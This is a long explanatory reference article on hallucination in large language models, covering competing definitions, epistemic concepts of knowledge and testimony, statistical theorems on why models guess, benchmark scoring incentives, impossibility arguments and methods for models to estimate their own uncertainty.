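# Hallucination in large language models as a problem of knowledge and justification

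## What is meant by hallucination, and why is it a question about knowledge?

In the study of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a hallucination is a plausible, confidently stated output that is false or unsupported by its source. For example, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong, and Claude's does not fit the letters. None of the replies was "I don't know" or a question about where the letters came from.

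In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) record two more expansions from an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4. One was the Pacific Gas and Electric Company, whose usual initials are PG&E, and the other was a "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau" that does not exist. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that such errors have become much rarer since the early models, but Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) still described them as a persistent problem of the most advanced models in the June 2026 revision of *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*.

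A chatbot's wrong answers are hard to recognize from their wording because it answers many other questions correctly in the same tone. Someone who believes one of the correct answers may therefore be right by luck. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, has long studied this problem and has terms for describing it.

### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given any run of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities (this step is sampling), adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back in. The loop runs until the draw produces a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

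p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "The capital of Australia is" the network gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.07. Over a hundred runs the loop will produce "Sydney" about seven times, with the same grammar and the same assurance as the correct answer. Developers can tilt the draw towards the likelier tokens, and the slip becomes rarer. That is no help where the likeliest continuation is itself false.

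These are probabilities of text. A high value means the words are likely to follow what came before, often but not always because the statement they make is true.

The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. Pretraining fits the network to a very large body of text by raising the probability it gives to the tokens that actually came next. In formal terms it minimises the average of −log p̂(x) over the training texts x, where p̂ is the model's own probability, so a text that the model treats as nearly impossible costs it heavily. Kalai and colleagues compare the result to autocomplete. With ideal training text, they write, autocomplete should get spelling right, yet given the opening "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" it may still supply a made-up date if that birthday appears nowhere in the text. Some date or other is what fits there. (Why this happens even with error-free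 data is a matter of statistics, and of the next section.)

Post-training then adjusts the model towards useful and accurate answers. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe a newly pretrained model as a completion machine, trained to predict the next word rather than to give users a good response. Developers first train it further on pairs of instructions and suitable responses. Then people rank competing responses to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards outputs that the second network scores highly. Because the score is a prediction of human preference, it favours truth only as far as the rankers could recognise it.

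OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can also abstain, for example by answering "I don't know". But the basic loop has no separate step that checks a finished sentence against the world. Some chatbots search the web first and add the results to the input, which often improves the answer, but the same loop still writes it.

### The standard definitions

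Definitions of hallucination differ mostly over what to check the output against. The simplest, in Horokh and Rizzo's notes, is false information that a language model outputs, which means checking the output against the world. Older research used a narrower definition. In computer vision, the word first referred to something useful, filling in plausible detail in an image. Machine translation researchers then used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Whether the word suits either use is a separate dispute.

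Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, define hallucination as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source, which they call the most inclusive and standard definition. They distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. Their example of the first is a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the article dates it to 2019. An example of the second is a summary's statement that China has already started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, when the article does not mention China. That statement might well be true, so under this definition, the most widely used early one, a hallucination need not be false. Ji and colleagues accept this and add that true additions can make a summary more informative,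 though most researchers treat them with caution because nobody can verify them from the source.

This division made sense for summaries and translations, which always have a source, but a question such as the one about PGGB comes without one. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed a second division, between factuality and faithfulness. A factuality hallucination conflicts with verifiable facts about the world or cannot be verified against them. Their examples include an answer that credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone and one that attributes the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed, to the building of the Eiffel Tower. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instruction, the supplied context, or the rest of the model's own output. In one example, the model is asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish and returns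 "The capital of France is Paris". In another, it is solving 2x + 3 = 11 and correctly reaches 2x = 8, but then concludes that x = 3.

The Paris answer is true, but it is still a hallucination on this scheme. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) states that an output can fail on faithfulness whether or not it is factually correct, and can fail on factuality whatever the input was.

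*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, goes further and removes factual error from the definition of hallucination. It keeps the terms intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, but defines the first as output inconsistent with the input and the second as output inconsistent with the model's training data. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked late in 2024 about the most recent Summer Olympics, and it answers Tokyo, in 2021. The answer is false, since the Paris Games had taken place by then, but it is not a hallucination under these definitions because it is consistent with the input and the training data. If the user instead supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars, and the model, asked to answer from it, says they took place in Paris, the answer is true but counts as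 an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

This view is partly right, because people judge one another in a similar way. A traveller who returns from a month without news and names last month's prime minister is mistaken but not careless. The distinction is also useful in practice because the remedies differ. Abstaining prevents a hallucination but doesn't supply missing facts, which access to documents can do. Still, the standard is hard to apply because outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contain. Bang and colleagues themselves build their test questions from Wikipedia on the assumption that most advanced models trained on it. The standard is also very lenient in one respect, since it exempts any output that some part of the training data supports. A model that repeats a conspiracy theory from a single web page would meet this standard, though no one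 would excuse a journalist for doing the same.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the distinction between hallucination and factuality, and notes that a benchmark's definition of hallucination directly shapes what it measures.

Liu and colleagues try to bring the competing definitions under one. They start from a model that has read "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination, since it contradicts the source, and one who works on general questions might not, since it is true. Their proposal is to make the standard explicit each time. An evaluator specifies a reference world W (a document, a database, the real world), a view of how much of that world is available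 to the model, and a conflict policy P for cases where sources disagree. A truth function T then assigns each claim c in the output one of three values: true, false or unknown. For an input x, an output y hallucinates if and only if

there is a claim c in y such that T(x, c) = false, given W and P.

The Holmes answer is a hallucination if W is the passage, but not if W is the real world. The formula shows that researchers who disagree about a case often agree about the facts. However, it does not fit every earlier definition as well as Liu and colleagues suggest. The article neither confirms nor contradicts the sentence about Chinese vaccine trials, so the sentence is classed as "unknown" and does not count as a hallucination unless the evaluator adds a rule that whatever the source omits is false. Ji and colleagues had objected to such a sentence because it lacked support.

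### Belief, justification and knowledge

A true statement can also be faulty because it lacks support. In the survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) call a response a "procedural hallucination" if every statement in it is true but the training data supports none of them. They describe its correctness as "merely coincidental". Their formal condition is too strict, because it requires support from a single training text and would treat a sound conclusion drawn from two texts together as unsupported. The idea behind the condition is much older than language models.

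A belief is something a person takes to be true. If a woman packs an umbrella because she believes it will rain, whether her belief is true depends only on the weather. Justification is what makes a belief reasonable or well founded. Her belief is justified if she read the forecast, but not if she relied on her horoscope, even if the horoscope turns out to be right. Robin Hill, who teaches computer science and writes on chatbots and testimony in Communications of the ACM, gives justified true belief as the usual starting point for defining knowledge.

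Most philosophers now think that even this is not enough for knowledge. A man glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and believes that it is three o'clock. He is right, and he has the same reason to trust the clock that anyone would have, but he does not know the time.

Philosophers also disagree about what justifies a belief. Internalism is the view that justification depends on reasons the believer can find by reflection. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. For example, a mother hears steps on the stairs and believes that her daughter is home. She is nearly always right about this, though she could not describe what she hears in the steps. For a reliabilist, her success rate is enough to justify the belief. An internalist requires a reason she could bring to mind, perhaps the memory of having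 been right so often.

Many philosophers also require knowledge to be safe, meaning that a belief formed in the same way could not easily have been false. If a kitchen clock sometimes sticks, someone who reads the right time from it while it is running could easily have been wrong, and so on this view does not know the time. A chatbot's correct answer is unsafe in the same way if sampling again would probably have produced a wrong one.

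The remaining two terms are testimony and assertion. In philosophy, testimony is any act of telling someone something, from which the hearer may come to know it. Hill's examples are a person who knows her birthday because her parents told her, and one who knows the way to a restaurant because a man on the corner told her. The difficulty, Hill points out, is that everyone treats being told something as a way of coming to know it, even though people tell each other falsehoods all the time and nobody can know what is false. Assertion is the speech act of presenting something as true and taking responsibility for its truth. You can fairly complain to a colleague who tells you that the train leaves at 9:40 if it left at 9:20, but not to an actor who speaks the same words on stage.

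### Three separate questions

These terms let us divide the question of whether one can get knowledge from a chatbot into several. One is whether the model knows anything, which depends on whether any state of the network counts as a belief and is connected to the truth in the right way. Another is whether the model tells anyone anything, which depends on whether its output is an assertion and on who, if anybody, is responsible for it. A further question is whether the person who reads the output comes to know what it states. That depends partly on what she has reason to think about the system and what else she has heard.

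People often run these questions together, but a "no" to the first does not settle the others, at least not without further argument. A thermometer neither knows the temperature nor tells anyone about it, yet a person who reads it can come to know that it is freezing. In Hill's view, a chatbot does not keep track of information about the world, so it cannot have even the kind of belief that programmers store in a database. She thinks its response still carries information about what a lot of people say on a topic, which is useful to the extent that those people are coherent and diverse.

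A hearer can also fail to gain knowledge from a speaker who has it. A witness may know what happened and report it truthfully, but a juror who has just heard from a source she trusts that the witness is a habitual liar does not come to know it. Philosophers call information like the warning about the witness a defeater, because it removes or weakens the justification a belief would otherwise have.

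Suppose a fourth chatbot had answered the opening question with "Production Guild of Great Britain", and this was the body the questioner meant. The network might have stored the fact securely, or sampling might have produced the name by chance. Either way, a questioner who had just read the other three answers would have good reason to doubt this one.

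## Why do language models state falsehoods with confidence?

In May 2025 Adam Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the day and month of Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. They report in the OpenAI preprint that three attempts produced "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three are wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. If the training data had contained a single wrong date, the model would probably have repeated it. The three different answers suggest that it had no date to repeat and made one up each time.

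According to their theorem, pretraining leads to such errors even if every training text is true. They also argue that developers then give models an incentive to guess, by judging them on tests where a confident guess scores better than an admission of ignorance. The preprint appeared in September 2025 and the revised paper in *Nature* in April 2026. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, works at Georgia Tech.

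### Errors from error-free text

Language models make some errors by repeating falsehoods in their training data. Kalai and his co-authors assume the data contains no falsehoods so that they can isolate errors with other causes. It isn't obvious that any would remain, because a model that answers every question with "I don't know" is never wrong, and neither is one that only recites its accurate training texts. A proof that errors remain has to show why pretraining tends not to produce such models.

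The proof compares writing with marking. Take all plausible texts and divide them into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. A test called Is-It-Valid then presents texts one at a time. Half of them come from the source of the training data, so they are valid, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do the marking, because it gives every text a probability. It accepts a text x if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Write err_iiv for the share of test items the model marks wrongly, and err for the probability that a text it generates is an error. Theorem 1 of Kalai and colleagues holds for any model:

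err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

So a model that is bad at telling valid texts from errors must also generate errors, at about twice the rate, less two corrections.

The correction |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more errors than valid texts, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. For a true-or-false question, the correction is 1 and the bound is uninformative, so multiple-choice questions need a separate theorem.

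Let T be the set of texts that the model accepts. The correction δ is the gap between p̂(T), the probability that the model's output falls in T, and p(T), the probability that a new text from the training source does.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the model can misclassify texts. If it accepts an error, that error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it counts at least twice as heavily in the output as in the test. If the model rejects valid texts, it has given them too little probability, and the remainder must go to other texts. When δ is small, the model places about as much probability on rejected texts as the training source does. The valid texts among them can take up at most |V|/|E| of that probability, since each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and the rest goes to errors.

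For a single birthday, the theorem's lower bound is very close to the actual error rate. A model with no information about a person spreads its probability evenly, so each date gets 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. The model accepts nothing, so δ is 0. The theorem therefore gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.73%. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

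The argument now depends on δ being small. δ is a weak measure of calibration, the match between probabilities and frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance, and likewise for every other percentage. A small δ requires a match at only one threshold, and even a model that gives every string the same probability meets this requirement. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Suppose a model puts 60% of its probability on the texts in T, while 70% of the training source falls there. Scaling up all those probabilities by a common factor would reduce the training loss, and this is an easy improvement for training to make.

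The two models that never err fail this condition badly. The model that always answers "I don't know" puts all its probability on one response, which makes up only a small part of real text. The model that only recites its training data never produces anything new, although the source of that data often would. Pretraining therefore steers models away from both behaviors.

To avoid errors, a model has to be badly calibrated about the probability of texts. If it declines whenever it lacks the facts, its output no longer resembles the texts that people write. The preprint from OpenAI concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models with no training beyond pretraining. It reproduces charts showing that, on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterward.

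### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn to spell words it has rarely seen because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. For facts of this kind, the error rate depends on how many are missing from the training data. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this from the data alone. If a naturalist has caught 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them are the only one of their species in the collection, then about one in five of her next catches should be a species she doesn't have yet.

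Suppose the training data contain 1,000 mentions of birthdays, of which 200 concern people whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate, the fraction of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, is then 20%. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further questions from the same source will concern people whose birthday is not in the training data. A base model imitates its training text, so it gives a date for these people as readily as for anyone else, and the date is wrong 364 times out of 365. The model will therefore answer at least about 20% of birthday questions incorrectly.

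In full, writing sr for the singleton rate, N for the number of training examples and |E_c| for the number of wrong answers to question c, the theorem in *Nature* states that with at least 99% probability

err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

The third term is large for small datasets. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the formula guarantees a minimum error rate of about 18% for 100 million examples, but less than 8% for one million. The guarantee approaches "at least 20%" as the data grow.

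The one-off facts serve only to estimate how many facts are missing from the training data altogether, and a model can still get the one-off facts right. In the proofs supplied with their article, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that remembers every fact it has seen, even once, and guesses evenly about the others. Its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best a calibrated model can do. The singleton rate counts mentions and not people. In the birthday example, the other 800 mentions might concern just 100 famous people, in which case two thirds of all the people appear once while the singleton rate is still 20%.

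This also explains some of the confidence. An obituary gives a date of birth without expressing doubt about it, and the base model reproduces that confident tone along with the format. Adding more "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem, because the theorem holds even when the text contains plenty of it. Writers use the phrase for facts they don't know, and the model's data is missing different facts.

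The theory fits the fact that models rarely get national capitals or Einstein's birthday wrong, since both appear many times in the training data. Kalai and colleagues also report that follow-up experiments by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns largely confirm the relation between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

### The puzzle of invented references

They also raise the case of invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations but do not fit the explanation so well. Authors want people to find their work, so a published article turns up on a personal web page, in a CV, on a publication server and in the reference lists of other articles, and few references should therefore be singletons.

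This does not contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum rate. But something other than missing data must be involved, and Kalai and colleagues suggest a poor model of the facts. A neural network trained on many mentions of a title may still store it less reliably than a database filled from the same texts. They give two other examples of poor models. Older language models chose each word based only on the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model has the same input, "out of", and no way to choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two openings are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. In the other example, DeepSeek-V3 counted 2 or 3 Ds in DEEPSEEK across ten trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide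 the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

Kalai and colleagues' explanation of hallucinated references is plausible, but they offer it only as a possibility. They measure neither the singleton rate of references nor how well a network stores them. If they are right, the singleton rate is a poor guide to where a model will hallucinate, because it predicts almost no hallucinated references, which are a notorious problem.

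Other idealisations in the theorem also matter. It treats a text as either valid or an error, so a long biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is wrong throughout. Whether a response is valid depends only on the prompt, so the theorem can't account for the misunderstanding when someone asks about phones, means landlines and gets an answer about mobiles. The version with prompts also assumes that the training data contain dialogues with the same mix of questions that users ask. Kalai and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic and expect even more errors when this assumption fails, but the error rate could also be lower. If users mostly ask about famous people, fewer of their questions will concern missing facts than the training data would suggest.

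### Why guessing survives post-training

Since post-training changes the model's responses anyway, it could teach the model to abstain. In the view of Kalai and colleagues, the usual tests discourage this. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know". On such a test any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining, just as it does for a student in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. (Whether "guessing" is the right word for what a model does is a question for a later section.)

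Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4 because it does not help the user, while a fair reply containing hallucinations can score 5 or 6.

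The familiar remedy is a penalty for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with probability q of being right can expect q − (1 − q)L from answering, which is positive only if

q > L / (1 + L)

With L = 3, the threshold is 75%. A model that is 60% sure would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain. With L = 1, the threshold falls to 50%, and the same model should answer because it would score 0.2 points on average. This assumes that the model has a usable estimate of q, which the next section examines.

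No single value of L suits every use, because an invented capacity limit for a lift could do far more harm than an invented expansion of an acronym. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, in which the question includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. Closed rubrics leave these rules out. They want developers to add the rules to the main benchmarks instead of building more hallucination tests, which attract little attention. When both OpenAI models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%.

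### An experiment with stated penalties

An experiment in February 2026 tested whether open rubrics would encourage a developer to adopt a technique that reduces hallucination. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood, and if not, the output became "I don't know". The table gives the average score per question for four frontier models with and without this check.

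| Model | Closed, no penalty | Closed, L = 1 | Open, no penalty | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, but it also removes many errors. The score with a penalty of 1 is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers. This falls from 44% to 14% for GPT-5 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who judged the check by accuracy would discard it, even though it cuts GPT-5's errors by two thirds. With open rubrics, the check improves every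 score.

At the higher penalties, L = 3 and L = 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, although the question stated the scoring rules. Always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher.

The table makes the case for openness look stronger than it is. The check also raises every score in the second column, where the rubric is closed, so the penalty alone can reverse the incentive. The gains in the third column are only one or two points and come from a different procedure. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so there the model picked the better of its two answers. Openness does make comparisons between models fairer. If the question doesn't state the penalty, a cautious model wins under one scoring rule and a bold one under another, and developers have to agree on which rule is right. Kalai and colleagues concede that closed questions are more like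 ordinary use, since people seldom tell a chatbot how sure it has to be.

More importantly, nobody trained a model in this experiment. It shows which scoring rules favour a particular technique, and the survey shows how benchmarks award points. The claim that hallucination persists because developers pursue these points is a reasonable inference from the two, but neither tests it directly. OpenAI's release of GPT-5-mini is some evidence that the pressure to score well is not overwhelming, since the model declined to answer most SimpleQA questions and was less accurate than an older model.

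### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Several authors have argued that no training or testing could eliminate hallucination. The OpenAI preprint gives a counterexample, a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. The program can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates because it answers everything else with "I don't know". Any proof that hallucination is inevitable must therefore contain an assumption that rules this program out, and that assumption differs from proof to proof.

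*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) applies Georg Cantor's diagonal argument to language models. It assumes that every input has exactly one correct output, and it counts a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, the model gets some input wrong. The argument uses a table with a row for each model at each stage of training and a column for each possible input. The paper defines the correct output for the first input to differ from the first row's output, the correct output for the second input to differ from the second row's, and so on. Each row is then wrong on at least one input, so every model in the table hallucinates. If the correct output for the nth input differs from the outputs of all the first n rows, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs at every stage.

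The argument is valid, but it relies on a set of truths constructed so that the models fail. Nobody has any reason to think that the facts of chemistry or history have this structure. Xu and colleagues give a more practical example with problems that take more computing time than current models have, such as listing all 2ⁿ strings of length n in a two-letter alphabet. But a model can decline such a task. Under their formal definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination because it differs from the one correct output, yet they also write that a model that never answers never hallucinates. If abstaining doesn't count as an error, the database program avoids hallucination. They also accept that their main theorem does not apply to systems that consult outside sources of knowledge.

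Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal result but deny that it matters in practice. An infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a million pages, and nobody will ever ask one. They prove that the probability of hallucination can be made as close to zero as one likes, given a suitable algorithm, enough good data and some knowledge of how long the inputs will be. If a real model hallucinates often, the cause is its data or its algorithm. The diagonal argument therefore doesn't explain errors like the PGGB answers. But the result is less hopeful than the title suggests. Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about the structure of language or of the truth, so "enough" data presumably means data that cover nearly everything users will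 ask, and the singleton rate shows that real data fall far short of that.

Kalai and Vempala proved in 2024, in a forerunner of the *Nature* theorems, that calibrated models must hallucinate. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that within the same framework, giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. They define innovation as the probability that a model's output lies outside its training data, and prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, hallucinate. More data alone therefore cannot prevent hallucination in a model that continues to innovate. A model that hallucinates must also innovate, because the framework assumes that all training statements are true, so any false statement must be new.

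This result depends heavily on the assumption that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. That is nearly right for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic. The database program's calculator, for example, can innovate by producing a correct sum that appears in no training text. By treating all unseen statements alike, the framework excludes learning a rule and applying it to a new case, which is much of what people want from a language model. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that the framework has no prompts and no notion of truth beyond what the source of the training data might contain, so for a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. They expect more realistic conditions to leave the conclusions intact or strengthen them, but that is doubtful when those conditions include patterns a model can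 learn.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) requires more of hallucination control than the absence of falsehood. It treats the components of a network as bidders in an auction, each with partial knowledge and competing to shape the answer. The revised theorem applies when a question makes the components contest a fact that they all hold. In that case, no way of combining them can meet four requirements at once: report the knowledge truthfully, add no confidence beyond what the components supply, keep every relevant component involved, and give the best answer the knowledge supports.

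Abstaining does not avoid the problem, because the theorem counts it as a failure too. In the paper's example, a model has information that countries A and B held talks and that A wanted a trade agreement, but none about the outcome. If it replies that it has no information about the outcome, it is truthful but withholds something relevant. If it announces a 15% cut in tariffs, it has invented the detail. A third reply would be that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that the outcome is unknown. Karpowicz objects only that this may seem irritating and unsatisfying next to a decisive answer, which is no objection for someone who wants the truth. The theorem limits how many virtues an answer can combine, but it does not show that any answer has to be false. Karpowicz states that the excess confidence the theorem identifies can accompany a correct answer. He adds that in a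 transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, the size of this excess depends on how one divides the network into parts, even though the output stays the same.

The least mathematical argument holds up best against the database program. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025), who was not part of the 2024 team, agrees that a model can avoid many supposedly inevitable errors by answering "I don't know". Errors that contradict facts in the model's own training data are also correctable in principle. Other errors come from generalising. In an open world, the future need not resemble the past and nobody can list the tasks in advance, so no amount of experience guarantees that a generalisation will be correct. Bertrand Russell's turkey, fed at the same hour every day, expects to be fed on the day of its slaughter. A second model trained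 to catch the first one's errors would also have to generalise, so it would sometimes be wrong too.

This is true of every learner, including people. The open-world argument would show hallucination to be inevitable only if every mistaken generalisation counted as a hallucination, however tentatively the model stated it. But the definition of hallucination at the start of this reference requires confidence, and the argument doesn't rule out a model that marks its generalisations as uncertain.

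Bowen Xu is more convincing about the drawbacks of abstaining. A system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2, and one that declines because the answer isn't stored is of little use. The database program avoids errors by answering almost nothing. Frequent abstention doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because it helps only on questions the system would otherwise get wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer nearly two thirds of the SimpleQA questions, and more than half of the answers it did give were wrong.

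## Can a model tell what it knows from what it is guessing?

A penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model has some indication of when it is likely to be wrong. GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA suggest that its indication was not very good. Researchers have been looking for better ones since at least 2022 and have found several that work moderately well, but none that reliably identifies individual errors.

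### Asking the model to rate itself

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied four Anthropic models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Most of the work used models that had only been pretrained. The largest model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the model only has to compare the options. Kadavath and colleagues therefore replaced the last option with "none of the above", which is right only if every other option is wrong. Accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely.

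For open questions, they let the model answer, then showed it the answer and asked whether it was true or false. They call the probability it gives to "true" P(True). Without examples, P(True) was usually close to 50% and of little use. With twenty examples, it became reasonably well calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped. All the models judged smaller models' answers better than their own, perhaps because a model already rates its own answers as plausible.

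They also trained the models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers from the model. If 20 were correct, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data. An extra output on the network learned to predict the probability of the "I know" label, called P(IK).

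The table shows how well P(IK) separated questions the largest model could mostly answer from those it couldn't. It reports AUROC, the probability that a random question from the first group gets a higher score than a random question from the second. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
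| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The model's training on trivia carried over to other tasks, but often weakly. On story completion, it gave low P(IK) scores to nearly everything. P(IK) did rise, as it should, when the prompt included a document containing the answer or a hint for a maths problem.

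P(IK) may measure how hard a question is in general rather than what the model knows. Anyone can guess that a question about a minor treaty is harder than one about the capital of France, without knowing anything about the model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, so P(IK) partly reflects something specific to the model. It is unclear how much of the rest is general difficulty.

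A model can be right without knowing the answer. In an example from Owain Evans, a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100, meaning one divisible by a number other than 1 and itself. It could name numbers at random and be right about three times in four. Its P(IK), the estimated probability that it knows the answer, should then be about 0.75, although it may have no idea what a composite number is.

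Post-training makes models less well calibrated, as the charts for GPT-4 suggested. Kadavath and colleagues saw this in their own chatbots, but they could largely correct it by flattening all the probabilities with one fixed temperature setting. Post-training seems to have made those models overconfident without removing their information about which answers were likely to be right. The researchers warn that heavier training might cause miscalibration that this kind of adjustment can't fix.

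### Asking the same question again

A model that doesn't know an answer tends to give a different one each time it is asked, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this into a test in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. In their example, a model was asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one.

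The difficulty is that correct answers vary too, at least in their wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with one meaning. The method therefore draws several answers (ten in the main experiments) and uses a second language model to compare them. If two answers imply each other, given the question, they go into the same group. The spread over groups is the semantic entropy:

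SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of group c and the sum runs over all groups. In the simplest version, P(c) is the share of the answers that fall in the group. This version needs no access to the model's internal probabilities, and it works about as well as the one that uses them.

DeepSeek-V3's three dates form three groups with a share of 1/3 each, so the entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10. The three sentences about Paris form one group, so the entropy is 0. A measure based on exact wording would give 1.10 in both cases. If ten answers about the capital of Australia included seven for Canberra, two for Sydney and one for Melbourne, the entropy would be about 0.80.

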